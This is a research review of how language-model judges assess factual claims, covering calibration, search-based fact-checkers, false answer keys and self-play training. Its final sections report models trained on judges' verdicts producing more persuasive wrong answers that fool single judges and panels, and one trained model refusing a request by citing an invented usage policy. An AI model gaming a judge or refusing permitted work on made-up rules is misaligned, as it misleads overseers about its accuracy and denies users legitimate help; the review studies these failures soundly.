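The most important condition is that δ is small, because training after the base stage can violate it. "I don't know" counts as a valid response, so a model could avoid all errors by answering only what it can look up in a fixed list and declining everything else, but its δ would be large. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) restates the theorem and says that well-trained assistants should be poorly calibrated in this sense. OpenAI's summary for general readers, *Why language models hallucinate*, lists the inevitability of hallucinations as a misconception.

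### Asking a model whether its answer is true

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) did ask models for verdicts in an early experiment, reported in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They used Anthropic's models of the time, the largest of which had 52 billion parameters. After a model answered a question, they showed it the answer again as a "proposed answer" and asked it to choose between "(A) True" and "(B) False". They called the probability it gave to "(A)" P(True).

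The tasks included trivia, arithmetic, school mathematics and programming. The 52-billion-parameter model's answers with a P(True) above 50% were far more likely to be correct than its answers overall, and this advantage grew with model size. But without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%.

Models of every size were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the answers came from smaller models than when they were their own. They were also well calibrated on answer options written by people. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that a model's own answers are harder to judge because they lie close to the line between what it classifies as true and false, or because it is overconfident about them. Later studies found the same problem when judges graded their own work.

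When the model saw five of its own answers before judging one of them, its verdicts improved considerably for short answers and less for long ones. In a related test, the researchers replaced one option in multiple-choice questions with "none of the above", and accuracy and calibration fell sharply. A model can find the best of several options without being able to tell whether any of them is right. A judge that sees only one answer has the harder task of deciding whether that answer is right.

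The researchers also tested whether a model can recognise questions it can't answer. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and trained the model to predict, from the question alone, what share of its answers would be correct. On new trivia questions, the largest model's predictions had an AUC of 0.864 for separating questions it could usually answer from the rest. On school mathematics, which wasn't part of this training, the AUC was only 0.624. The model may partly have learned which questions are hard in general, since two models with different training data were only somewhat better at predicting their own success than each other's.

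These models are four years old, and the experiments mostly used base models, so the results are weak evidence about today's judges. The method is still in use, and it served as a baseline in a more careful study of recognition.

### Knowledge that a model holds but does not express

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) define a model's knowledge of a fact by how it ranks answers to a question. They pair every correct answer with every plausible wrong one and give each answer a score. The model's knowledge, K, is the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher, and the model knows the fact fully if K is 1. K depends on where the scores come from, so the researchers could compare what a model expresses with what its internal state contains.

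They used three external scores: the model's probability of writing the answer, that probability adjusted for length, and P(True). For the internal score, they trained a probe, a simple linear classifier that uses the model's activations after it has processed a question and an answer to estimate whether the answer is correct. They tested the probe on questions that were not used in training.

The models were Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. About 1,700 test questions asked for a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a record label or an author. The researchers sampled 1,000 answers to each question. On average, the true answer was missing from the samples for 64% of questions, and in those cases the researchers added it. Another language model then labeled all the answers by comparing them with the true one.

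The internal score ranked answers better than every external score in all 12 combinations of model and question type. On average, K was 40% higher in relative terms than with the best external score. The relative gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. P(True) was always the best external score, so these models were better at verifying answers than their likelihood of writing them would suggest.

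One question asks which company makes the Volvo B58. Volvo's B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same code. The table shows Gemma's scores for the six answers in the paper's example.

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | P(True) | Probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
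| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |

Of the eight pairs of a correct and a wrong answer, the probability of writing the answer ranks three correctly, P(True) ranks five, and the probe ranks all eight. But a judge usually has to accept or reject a single answer. With a cutoff of 0.5, P(True) would accept both correct answers and two of the BMW answers, while the probe would reject all six answers. Gemma fully knows this fact by the paper's definition, but neither score gives reliable verdicts at that cutoff. A high K is better evidence that a model can compare answers than that it can grade them one at a time.

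Some of the model's knowledge was hard to elicit. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong one, although the model hadn't produced it once in 1,000 attempts. The share was 7.2% when the model also had to give the true answer a probability below 1%. The probe had learned mostly from correct answers that the model gave as its first choice. If it had only favored likely answers, it would have ranked these unlikely ones low, so the result is fairly good evidence of stored knowledge.

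The practical gains were smaller. The models' first-choice answers were right 21.2% of the time on average. Choosing the answer with the highest probe score from 1,000 samples raised this to 23.7%, and adding the true answer to the samples raised it to 32.0%. The last case resembles a judge's position when a candidate model supplies the right answer. But a judge that states its verdict in words, as in P(True), can't use everything the probe can read. Gekhman and colleagues tested only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters because the method is so computationally intensive, so the size of the gap in leading models is unknown.

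### How recognition and recall come apart

Davidson and colleagues trained eight small open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and tested them throughout training. The models could verify a fact before they could produce it. When training moved on to unrelated facts, recall of the first facts collapsed, while recognition declined more slowly.

Much larger models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, showed a similar order when tested on stock prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. For events with little coverage, the models could neither recall the value nor tell it from a false one. With more coverage they could recognize it, and with still more they could also recall it. They never fully reached that last stage with lottery numbers, even the most recent ones. This fits the theorem on arbitrary facts. Recognition helps a judge with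 moderately rare facts, but not with facts it has hardly encountered.

A judge that can state the current fact may still recognise an outdated one as correct. Davidson and colleagues changed the answer to an invented fact and trained the models on the new version. When asked, the models gave the new answer, but they accepted both the old and new answers as correct. The training text did not mention that the old answer was wrong, and real updates seldom do. A judge might catch the contradiction if it had to answer the question before seeing the candidate answer.

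Further training can make facts harder or easier for a model to recall. In *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026), training on a specialized subject lowered a model's accuracy on open trivia questions from 65.0% to 44.0%, while its scores on two multiple-choice tests held steady or rose slightly. The tests cover different facts, so this is only indirect evidence that the model could still recognize what it no longer recalled. In *Beyond Reasoning* (2026), reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers that a model rarely gave, and the model came to give them reliably. This method requires the right answer to appear occasionally, so there would be nothing to reward for facts like those that never appeared in 1,000 attempts.

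### What current models know, and when they guess

Calderon and colleagues found that leading models had stored nearly all the facts in their test, and that many remaining errors were failures of recall. Models can make more errors on tests built from harder questions. In FACTS Parametric, part of *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), models answer 2,104 questions without any tools. Each answer is a single fact that Wikipedia contains and that many users have shown interest in. The researchers chose the less popular topics among these and kept questions that were difficult for several open models.

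Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 76.4% correctly, Gemini 2.5 Pro 63.2%, GPT-5 55.8%, Claude 4.5 Opus 30.6% and GPT-5 mini 16.0%. Newer models have since replaced all of these. Wikipedia was very probably in every model's training data, so the spread still suggests that a model can fail to produce a fact that is public and widely copied. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether a model guessed or declined when it lacked the answer.

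Kalai and colleagues point out that ordinary scoring rewards guessing. If a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, guessing can only help. On the factual test SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini got over three-quarters of the questions wrong and still had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5 mini, which declined to answer far more often and made many fewer errors. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 3 and "I don't know" scores 0, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure.

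The 2026 paper also had four leading models answer each SimpleQA question twice and then judge whether their two answers agreed. If a model judged that they didn't, it declined to answer. All four models made fewer errors this way but also gave fewer correct answers, so their scores would fall on a leaderboard based on accuracy.

Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, penalizes guessing in a test called AA-Omniscience. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. In the first results, from late 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero, and Gemini 3 Pro led with 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. By about September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with 44.

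The firm also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is the share of the questions a model doesn't answer correctly on which it gives a wrong answer instead of declining. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy at that time, 67%, and a net score of 43. Leaving aside any partly correct answers, it must therefore have answered about 24% of the questions wrongly and declined about 9%, a hallucination rate of roughly 73%. The lowest rate, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, which shows that knowing a lot and declining when you don't know are separate abilities.

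In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that were public or had become too easy, added new ones and corrected unclear ones, so scores from before and after the change aren't strictly comparable. Accuracy on the revised test counts for 10% of the firm's overall index of model ability, and a low hallucination rate counts for 5%.

FACTS Parametric and AA-Omniscience test how well a model answers questions, not how well it judges answers. A model may recognize a fact that it couldn't have recalled, so its accuracy on these tests can understate how many errors it would catch as a judge. A low guessing rate when answering also doesn't guarantee caution when judging. A model that declines to name a cartoon's voice actor might still accept the name that another model supplies, particularly if its instructions allow only "correct" or "incorrect". Measuring this would require giving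 the model false claims about facts it doesn't know, along with true ones, and letting it decline to judge.

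## Judges that search the web or are handed a reference

A judge that lacks a fact, such as who voiced a cartoon character, can look it up. If evidence could fully replace knowledge, we could trust the verdicts of a small model with a search engine. Researchers have tested this in two ways. Some let the judge search the web for evidence. Others give it a reference answer and check whether it follows that answer, even when the answer contradicts what the judge learned in training.

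### SAFE

The best-known judge with a search engine is SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), which Wei, Yang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Long-form factuality in large language models*. A language model checks a long answer in five steps:

1. It splits the answer into short facts.
2. It rewrites each fact so that it makes sense alone, for instance by replacing "she" with a name.
3. It discards facts that don't bear on the question.
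4. For each remaining fact, it writes a Google query, reads the results and writes another query, several times over.
5. It rates the fact as supported or not supported by the results.

Wei and colleagues ran SAFE, their judge that searches the web, on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was already well behind the best models of 2024. SAFE agreed with crowd workers on 72% of about 16,000 facts from biographies. The researchers examined 100 of the disagreements themselves and sided with SAFE in 76. SAFE cost about $0.19 per answer, compared with $4 for the human raters.

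If SAFE was right whenever it agreed with the crowd workers, and the 100 cases were typical of their disagreements, it rated about 93% of the facts correctly (72% plus 76% of the other 28%). The true figure is probably lower, because SAFE and the crowd workers could make the same mistake. The comparison also doesn't show how many false claims SAFE accepted, or how much the search added to what GPT-3.5 already knew. Later studies have looked more closely at both questions.

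### How a false claim gets through

Suppose a candidate contains this sentence: "Barbara Liskov, who finished a doctorate at Stanford in 1968, was the first woman in the United States to receive a PhD in computer science." The claim is false, since Mary Kenneth Keller received hers in 1965. A judge that searches the web can still miss the error at several points.

The model can lose the error when it splits a sentence into facts, before any search begins. If it splits the sentence into "Barbara Liskov received a PhD in computer science" and "Barbara Liskov finished a doctorate at Stanford in 1968", it has dropped the words "the first woman", and both remaining facts are true. In *VERIFACT* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), four people checked 451 facts that SAFE's method had extracted from chatbot answers. About 13% were incomplete, and half of those had lost a condition. One answer included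 a prediction that the price of gold could drop by 20–50% or more if demand for gold jewelry disappeared, but the extracted fact omitted that condition.

When annotators restored the missing context, 24.9% of the corrected facts received a different verdict. Supported facts fell sharply in number and contradicted ones rose, so the lost context had made the answers look more accurate than they were. Liu and colleagues added a step in which three models look for incomplete facts and rewrite them. On answers chosen because they had many incomplete facts, this cut the share of such facts from 56.7% to 22.5%. GPT-4o was one of the three models and also counted the incomplete facts, which may have made the result look better than it was, but a version without GPT-4o still cut the share to 26.3%.

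Even if splitting preserves the claim's meaning, the judge may still write a bad query. A search for "Barbara Liskov PhD computer science" will return pages about Liskov, many of which never mention Keller. "First woman PhD computer science" is a better query, but the judge has to think of looking for someone other than Liskov. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026) cites search's sensitivity to wording as one reason to check claims without it, along with gaps in the index, out-of-date pages and delays that can reach several seconds per claim.

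A judge can also get stuck while searching. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) let Qwen 3.5, an open model with 9 billion parameters, choose its own searches in small collections of Wikipedia passages. In 99 of 193 investigations, the model stopped only because it had repeated an earlier step.

Even a good query fails if the page is missing or unreadable. Pavlíček and colleagues also tested 100 real-world claims against archived web pages. Human fact-checkers had cited web pages for 99 of the claims, but the archive held all the cited pages for only 39, and a single search gave the judge all of them for only six. In *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), which tests how well models check legal citations, 19.9% of the court opinions the models retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers. Without page numbers, a judge can't confirm that a quotation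 is on the cited page.

The search might instead return a biography that wrongly calls Liskov the first. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) built a fact-checking tool on SAFE's method and point out that the model's own judgment is the only check on the web pages. Most benchmarks use evidence from Wikipedia or pages chosen by experts, so it is hard to tell how often false pages mislead judges.

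Finally, a judge may have the right page and still reach the wrong verdict, for instance by reading "one of the first women" as "the first woman". In one of Pavlíček and colleagues' examples, the claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honoring workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The search found a sentence stating that the holiday honors those contributions. The judge reasoned correctly that the claim was false but entered "supported". A program that checks verdicts against the cited passages detected the mismatch and changed the verdict to "not enough information", which was also wrong.

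Judges often made errors even when they had good evidence. In one test, the researchers used small collections built from the evidence that human annotators had relied on, so searches almost always found the necessary evidence. The judge still got 62 of 228 claims wrong, and in 56 of those cases it had the complete evidence.

Some of the 56 were not misreadings. In 33, the final verdict was "not enough information". The checking program imposed 18 of those verdicts, and the judge itself gave the other 15, often because it required more explicit proof than the annotators did. For example, when a page called *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* science fiction, the judge would not reject the claim that it is a horror film. This standard is arguably reasonable, since a film can be both.

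### When the search finds nothing

A page with the right answer exists for the Liskov claim, but there may be none for many rare facts. The judge then has to decide how to interpret a search that finds nothing.

When a search finds nothing, that is good evidence against a claim that many pages ought to mention, but very weak evidence against an obscure one. Suppose that 80 of every 100 claims are true, and that a search never confirms a false claim or contradicts a true one. On well-documented subjects, the search confirms 95% of the true claims and contradicts 60% of the false ones. It finds nothing for 4 true claims and 8 false ones, so a claim without evidence is true only a third of the time. On obscure subjects, the search confirms 30% of the true claims and contradicts 10% of the false ones. It finds nothing for 56 true claims and 18 false ones, so a claim without evidence is true 76%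 of the time, only slightly less than the original 80%.

Experiments on real answers also show that a claim may be true or false when a search finds no evidence for it. Fatahi Bayat, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *FactBench*, built a system called VERIFY that refines its search query over five rounds and can label a statement "undecidable". Two people investigated 570 undecidable statements and found that 57% were factual and 43% were not. Some of these statements, such as a claim that a guidebook is a "solid foundation", were vague rather than about little-known facts. SAFE has no "undecidable" label, so it puts true claims without evidence in the same category as claims that a page contradicts.

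Another system, Factcheck-GPT, relies on the model's own knowledge when it finds no evidence. It matched human labels on individual statements more often than VERIFY did, but it accepted the statement that Prompt Engineering is a platform for testing prompts, when prompt engineering is a technique. Relying on memory makes the system a closed-book judge of the claims with the least evidence, and the model's memory of those is likely to be poor too.

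These design choices have a large effect on scores. On the hardest prompts in *FactBench*, SAFE found 67% of the facts in GPT-4o's answers to be supported, VERIFY found 76% and Factcheck-GPT found 87%. Missing evidence explains only part of the difference, because the systems also split text differently and VERIFY ran on a different model.

A judge may also fail to notice that it lacks evidence. Pavlíček and colleagues repeated their Wikipedia tests, replacing the small collections with a full copy of Wikipedia (20.8 million passages). The table shows how many claims the judge got right.

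| Wikipedia claims | Small collections | Full Wikipedia |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 128 claims that the evidence supports or refutes | 101 | 101 |
| 65 claims labeled "not enough information" | 49 | 14 |

For most of the 65 claims, the small collections contained nothing on the subject, and the judge usually recognized that it couldn't decide. The full Wikipedia has pages on the right subjects, and the judge tended to treat them as proof that a claim was true or false. Of its 51 errors on these claims, 48 were verdicts of "supported" or "refuted". Some of those verdicts may be correct, because Wikipedia might contain evidence that the annotators missed.

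In the other row of the table, the judge received complete evidence for 127 of the 128 claims with the small collections but for only 109 with the full Wikipedia, yet it got 101 right both times. Other passages may have been good enough, or Qwen may have already known some of the facts. A search-based judge's score can therefore include a good deal of closed-book judging.

### The same judge with and without evidence

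Researchers can measure what evidence adds by running the same judge with and without it. Findeis and colleagues did this with pairs of long factual answers, after adding errors to one answer in each pair. With a simple prompt, GPT-4o preferred the accurate answer 63% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. With a fact-checking tool, it did so 81% of the time. Human annotators picked the accurate answer about 77% of the time, excluding ties.

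But a more detailed prompt, which included an instruction for GPT-4o to write its own answer for comparison, raised accuracy to 78% without search. Adding the tool to that prompt gained only 2 more points. So GPT-4o had most of the knowledge it needed to catch these errors but did not use it under the simple prompt, much like the judges in Lin and colleagues' experiments with self-reference. A study that compares a search-based judge only with a badly prompted closed-book one will therefore overstate the value of search. The gain from search might be larger for rarer facts.

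Tools helped much more when they could settle the question directly. On difficult programming problems, running the code raised accuracy from 38% to 72%, even with the detailed prompt. A failed test is clear evidence of a bug, whereas a judge still has to interpret a web page. On school mathematics problems that GPT-4o had failed to solve, judges with tools reached only about 56% accuracy, and judges given the detailed prompt did better without tools.

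In *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2026) tested judges without a search step. Five open models judged claims closed-book, then again with the evidence sentences that come with each dataset. The gain depended more on the dataset than on the model. Accuracy rose by 14 to 20 points on FEVEROUS, 1 to 8 on ClimateFEVER and 1 to 10 on HOVER, whose claims combine facts from several articles. Even with the right sentences, no model judged more than 65% of the HOVER claims correctly. Merging different labeling schemes into "supports" and "refutes" may account for some of the errors, but the models also seem to have had trouble combining the facts.

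The researchers then buried the evidence in irrelevant text from the Wikipedia article on llamas. Accuracy was generally highest when the evidence came at the beginning or end of the prompt. Some judges can do worse with a long page that contains the evidence than with no page. In one of the worst cases, Llama 3.1 70B judged 44% of the ClimateFEVER claims correctly when the evidence was about four-fifths of the way through a prompt of 8,192 tokens, compared with 83% when it had no evidence. Qwen3-32B was much steadier, and on average it stayed above its score without evidence wherever the evidence was placed.

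Finding and choosing sources is also difficult. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had already fact-checked. Web search produced only moderate gains, even though PolitiFact's verdicts are on the web. When the models instead drew on a curated collection of PolitiFact's summaries, macro F1 (F1 averaged over the possible verdicts) rose by an average of 233%. These summaries nearly give the answer, so the gain shows what a model can do once someone else has found and interpreted the evidence.

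More searching doesn't necessarily help. When Pavlíček and colleagues let their judge choose its own searches in the full collections, it made 8 to 11 model calls per claim instead of about one, with no reliable gain in accuracy. They found the same on 714 new Wikipedia claims. Small differences mean little here, because when the researchers reran the single-search version on the full collections, the judge changed its verdict on 32 of 293 claims, even though its input was the same for all but one of them. Similarly, search left GPT-4o's recall almost unchanged in Xie and colleagues' test on FELM.

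Stronger models may make better use of extra steps. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, models that could search for and read court opinions caught more errors than models without those tools. GPT-5 had the highest recall and found more than 80% of misquotations and misrepresented rulings, while weaker models found around half. GPT-5 took about 15 steps per case, twice as many as Qwen3-8B, and used 39% of its actions to examine opinions it had already retrieved. Its advantage may therefore have come as much from careful reading as from searching.

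### When the key contradicts the judge

A judge that is given the right answer doesn't need to search for it. Cheng and colleagues use this approach to mark FACTS Search, a benchmark of how well models use a search engine. Gemini 2.0 Flash grades each response by comparing it with a reference answer. In the VERDICTS experiments, a correct reference removed most of a judge's disadvantage on questions it couldn't answer, but a reference helps only if the judge follows it.

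*Judging Against the Reference* tests this with false answer keys. One question asks who Mowgli's main enemy is in *The Jungle Book*. The researchers replaced the original key, Shere Khan, with Bing Russell, a random name from the same dataset. The judge graded two candidate answers, Shere Khan and Bing Russell, under each key. With the false key, it was supposed to accept Bing Russell and reject Shere Khan, which requires only comparing two names.

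The researchers did this with thirteen judges and four sets of factual questions. They also tried plausible swaps, such as replacing "volcanoes" with "glaciers" in a question about what makes up Iceland. The table gives the results, in percent, for random swaps on NQ-Open, a set of general-knowledge questions. Accuracy is the share of verdicts that agree with whichever key the judge received. A judge that followed the false key perfectly would score 100, 100 and 0 in the last three columns.

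| Judge | Accuracy, original key | Accuracy, false key | Accepts the answer that matches the false key | Accepts the true answer despite the false key |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 96.5 | 59.2 | 26.8 | 8.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.3 | 71.1 | 50.3 | 8.2 |
| GPT-5 | 98.4 | 95.7 | 98.7 | 7.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 97.6 | 64.2 | 54.3 | 25.9 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 93.9 | 69.8 | 74.9 | 35.4 |
| Qwen3 30B | 98.5 | 69.7 | 50.6 | 11.3 |
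| Qwen3 4B, reasoning | 98.1 | 83.5 | 96.2 | 29.3 |

GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 37 points. It fell further on SciQ, a set of science questions, from 98.5% to 49.8%, which is no better than guessing. Plausible swaps lowered its accuracy less, by 8 to 22 points depending on the dataset. A random name is often an absurd answer, which may make a judge more likely to ignore the answer key.

The judges failed in different ways. GPT-4o usually rejected both candidates, as if an answer had to agree with both the key and the model's own memory. The small reasoning model Qwen3 4B tended to accept both, especially on SciQ, where it accepted 93% of the answers that matched the false key and 76% of the true answers.

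The paper's conclusion that greater capacity does not solve the problem holds for several comparisons within model families, but not for GPT-5. GPT-5, the strongest judge tested, nearly always followed the key and lost at most 2.8 points in any of its eight tests. The reasoning version of Qwen3 30B also lost only 7.2 points on NQ-Open, compared with 28.9 for the ordinary version. The results for GPT-4o are therefore a poor guide to how newer judges behave.

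Prompting helped GPT-4o only partly. A direct instruction to rely solely on the key reduced the loss on NQ-Open from 37.3 to 22.5 points, while worked examples reduced it to 33.3. Asking for written reasoning reduced the loss for plausible swaps but increased it for random swaps on three of the four datasets. On SciQ it rose from 48.7 to 66.2 points. The researchers read 50 cases in which reasoning had turned a correct verdict into a wrong one, and GPT-4o had explicitly favored its own knowledge over the key in all of them. In the Mowgli case, it wrote that the key was incorrect, gave Shere Khan as the right answer and rejected Bing Russell.

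### Should a judge overrule a wrong key?

GPT-4o was right about Mowgli, and there is a good case for wanting judges to behave this way. Answer keys contain mistakes, as Krumdick and colleagues found with MT-Bench, and a judge that follows a faulty key repeats its mistakes. *Judging Against the Reference* argues that a judge given a key should apply it, even when the judge would have answered differently. That rule is sensible for someone who has checked the key, but less so otherwise.

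But most of the judges did not overrule the false keys well. When the key is false, a verdict is right about the world only if it disagrees with the key. A judge that consistently overruled false keys would score near 0% in this test, and one that consistently followed them would score near 100%. GPT-4o's 59% on NQ-Open means it was right about the world only 41% of the time. It was good at rejecting Bing Russell but hardly ever accepted Shere Khan, so a correct answer still failed because of the bad key. A judge would be more useful if it reported that the key looks wrong, so that a person could check it, but the prompts in this experiment asked only for a grade.

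GPT-5 accepted 98.7% of the false answers that matched a false key on NQ-Open. If it trusted web pages as much as it trusted the key, a single false page could lead it to pass an error it would have caught from memory. The experiment doesn't show whether it trusts them that much, because a judge may reasonably trust an official key more than a search result.

The judges were able to compare answers with a key, since they did so almost perfectly with the original keys. The design shows less clearly why they ignored the false ones, because a judge may keep to its own answer regardless of the key, or it may infer from an absurd name that the key is corrupt, and both lead to the same verdict.

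Since all the swapped keys were false, the swaps also can't show directly whether a judge would ignore a correct key that contradicts a mistaken belief, which is the more important case for a judge with gaps in its knowledge. Some indirect evidence comes from another part of the study, which took the questions each judge had answered differently from the original key and used the judge's own answer as the replacement. On NQ-Open, accuracy was almost the same with either key. The paper presents this as evidence that conflict with memory causes the failures. But on these questions the original key contradicted the judge's answer, and the judges followed it about as well as they followed their own answer. They seem to have held their mistaken beliefs weakly enough to give them up, or their answers were close to the key, as when GPT-4o answered "secularism" and the key was "separationism".

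The losses were also small for facts that change quickly, and larger for facts that never change. So a judge may be fairly likely to accept a key newer than its training data, although the researchers tested this with false answers, not real updates.

### How much of the gap evidence closes

The toy model from the first section can include evidence. Let k again be the share of the relevant facts that the judge knows. For the facts it doesn't know, let f be the share for which the right evidence reaches it, and u the share of those cases in which it uses the evidence correctly. The share of claims it can judge properly becomes

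k + (1 − k) · f · u.

Evidence therefore closes a fraction f · u of the gap. Pavlíček and colleagues' Wikipedia claims give a rough estimate of this fraction. A single search of the full Wikipedia found complete evidence for 109 of 128 claims, so f is about 0.85. With almost complete evidence, the judge was right on 101 of the 128, so u is about 0.79. At these values, evidence would close about two-thirds of the gap, and a judge that knew 30% of the facts could properly judge about 77% of the claims.

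This is probably too optimistic for rare facts. Wikipedia contained the evidence for all 128 claims, and the judge may have known some of the answers already, which would make u look higher than it is. The formula also leaves out cases where false or badly placed evidence causes the judge to get a claim wrong that it would have got right from memory.

A correct answer key sets f to 1 and makes the evidence much easier to use. With the key, Claude Opus 5.5 judged almost all the solar-cell answers correctly, so the gap nearly closes when the judge is strong and the answer is short. With search, f depends on whether anyone has published the fact and whether the judge can find the page. It is probably lowest for the obscure facts that a closed-book judge is also least likely to know.

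## Training a model against a judge that has no answer key

Using a closed-book judge's verdicts as a training reward makes the answers it accepts more common, whether or not they are true. The judge's misses then change the candidate model, as well as distorting the measurement as they do when the judge only scores answers. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Chenyu Zhou (2026) trained models on their own verdicts and then compared their answers with a hidden answer key.

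### The self-play loop

The main experiments use the small open model Qwen3-4B and GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems. The same model writes the answers and judges them, an arrangement known as self-play. Each round has four steps:

1. The model writes four answers to each of 128 training problems.
2. The model judges each answer without a key and gives it a score from 0 to 1. A score of 0.5 or more counts as acceptance.
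3. A program pairs accepted answers with rejected answers to the same problem.
4. Direct preference optimization, a training method that learns from such pairs, makes the accepted answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely.

After two rounds, Zhou checked whether the model's final answers to 1,319 test problems exactly matched the dataset's answers. The dataset's answers never appeared in a prompt and had no effect on the training.

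Qwen3-4B can solve most GSM8K problems if it reasons first. Zhou switched off its reasoning and asked only for a final answer and a short explanation in a fixed format, which lowered its accuracy to about 21%. This produced many errors without changing the problems or the judge.

On average over three runs, the share of answers that the judge accepted rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, while accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%. The judge's verdicts alone would have suggested a large improvement in accuracy when there was none.

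Before training, the model's pass rate was already 51 points above its accuracy, and training widened the gap by about 23 points. At the start, roughly 72% of the test answers the judge accepted were wrong. If the training problems were similar, most of the answers the model was trained to prefer were wrong too.

Two checks suggest that the answers themselves became more persuasive. On a subset of 128 problems, the original, untrained judge accepted 65% of the model's wrong answers before training and 89% afterward. When Zhou instead used the exact-match check as the reward, the judge's pass rate did not become inflated, and accuracy rose by about 3 points. After training with the judge's verdict as the reward, the accepted wrong answers were shorter and neatly laid out, but their arithmetic was wrong.

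The hidden check has to be an answer key or something equally reliable, because a second, stronger judge can fail too. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained models on the scores of small judges and evaluated them with a larger model, gpt-oss-120b. When the small judges did not reason, the training score rose while the score from gpt-oss-120b eventually fell, which exposed the problem. Both scores rose when the small judges did reason, but one trained model had learned to refuse the request, cite an invented usage policy and then declare the refusal appropriate. These experiments measured general quality instead of factual accuracy, but they show that a rising score from a stronger judge is weak evidence of improvement.

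### How large the gap can become

A judge accepts some correct answers and some wrong ones, so its pass rate is

accuracy × (1 − false-alarm rate) + (1 − accuracy) × miss rate.

Subtracting the accuracy gives the gap between what the judge reports and the truth:

gap = (1 − accuracy) × miss rate − accuracy × false-alarm rate.

Before training, Qwen3-4B had an accuracy of 0.209. As a judge, it had a miss rate of 0.651 and a false-alarm rate of about 0.036, so the gap is 0.515 − 0.008 = 0.507.

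The gap between pass rate and accuracy is largest when the judge accepts everything, where it equals 1 − accuracy. Zhou calls this bound falsifiable, but the gap can't exceed it at any given moment, because a pass rate can't exceed 1. The experiments can show only how close training brings the gap to the bound. The table uses accuracy before training to calculate the bound.

| Setting | Accuracy before training | Ceiling | Gap after training | Miss rate after training |
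| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K, no reasoning | 0.209 | 0.791 | 0.735 | 0.906 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K, no reasoning | 0.320 | 0.680 | 0.620 | 0.930 |
| Qwen3-4B, harder GSM8K variants, with reasoning | 0.836 | 0.164 | 0.086 | 0.540 |
| Qwen3-4B, TruthfulQA | 0.893 | 0.107 | −0.041 | not reported |

The gap can be small even when the judge is poor. In the third row, the judge accepted more than half of the wrong answers after training, but the gap was small because few answers were wrong.

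The problem doesn't always appear. When Zhou repeated the loop with Google's Gemma 3 12B, the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 percentage points in three of five runs and stayed about the same or fell in the other two. Llama 3.1 8B, which accepted only 13% of its own wrong answers at the start, showed a weaker effect than Qwen.

A judge can pass too many wrong answers even when the model reasons normally and hasn't been trained against it. In a programming test, Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each problem, and the judge chose one. With only one program to choose from, the judge's pass rate was 20 points higher than the share of programs that worked when run. With 16, it was 59 points higher, although the chosen programs worked only slightly more often (29% instead of 27%). The larger choice mainly gave the judge more chances to find an incorrect program that it would pass.

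### Larger judges, other families and panels

The model might have learned only the quirks of its own judge. To test this, Zhou had other judges grade the Qwen3-4B answers from before and after training. The panel in the last row consists of Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, and accepts an answer only if all three do.

| Judge | Miss rate before | Miss rate after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B, the model itself | 65.1% | 90.6% |
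| Qwen3-8B | 58.5% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
| Panel of three | 43.8% | 55.2% |

Every judge missed more errors after training, including judges from other companies that were not used in the training. The figures come from the run with the smallest effect. Averaged over three runs, the panel's miss rate rose to 65%.

Zhou attributes this to the judges all responding to how plausible an answer looks. Suppose half of all wrong answers look plausible, and each of three judges accepts 90% of those and 10% of the rest. Each judge then accepts 50% of wrong answers. If their mistakes were independent, all three would accept 12.5% of wrong answers. Because they find the same answers plausible, all three accept 36.5%. If training makes 90% of wrong answers look plausible, that figure rises to 66%.

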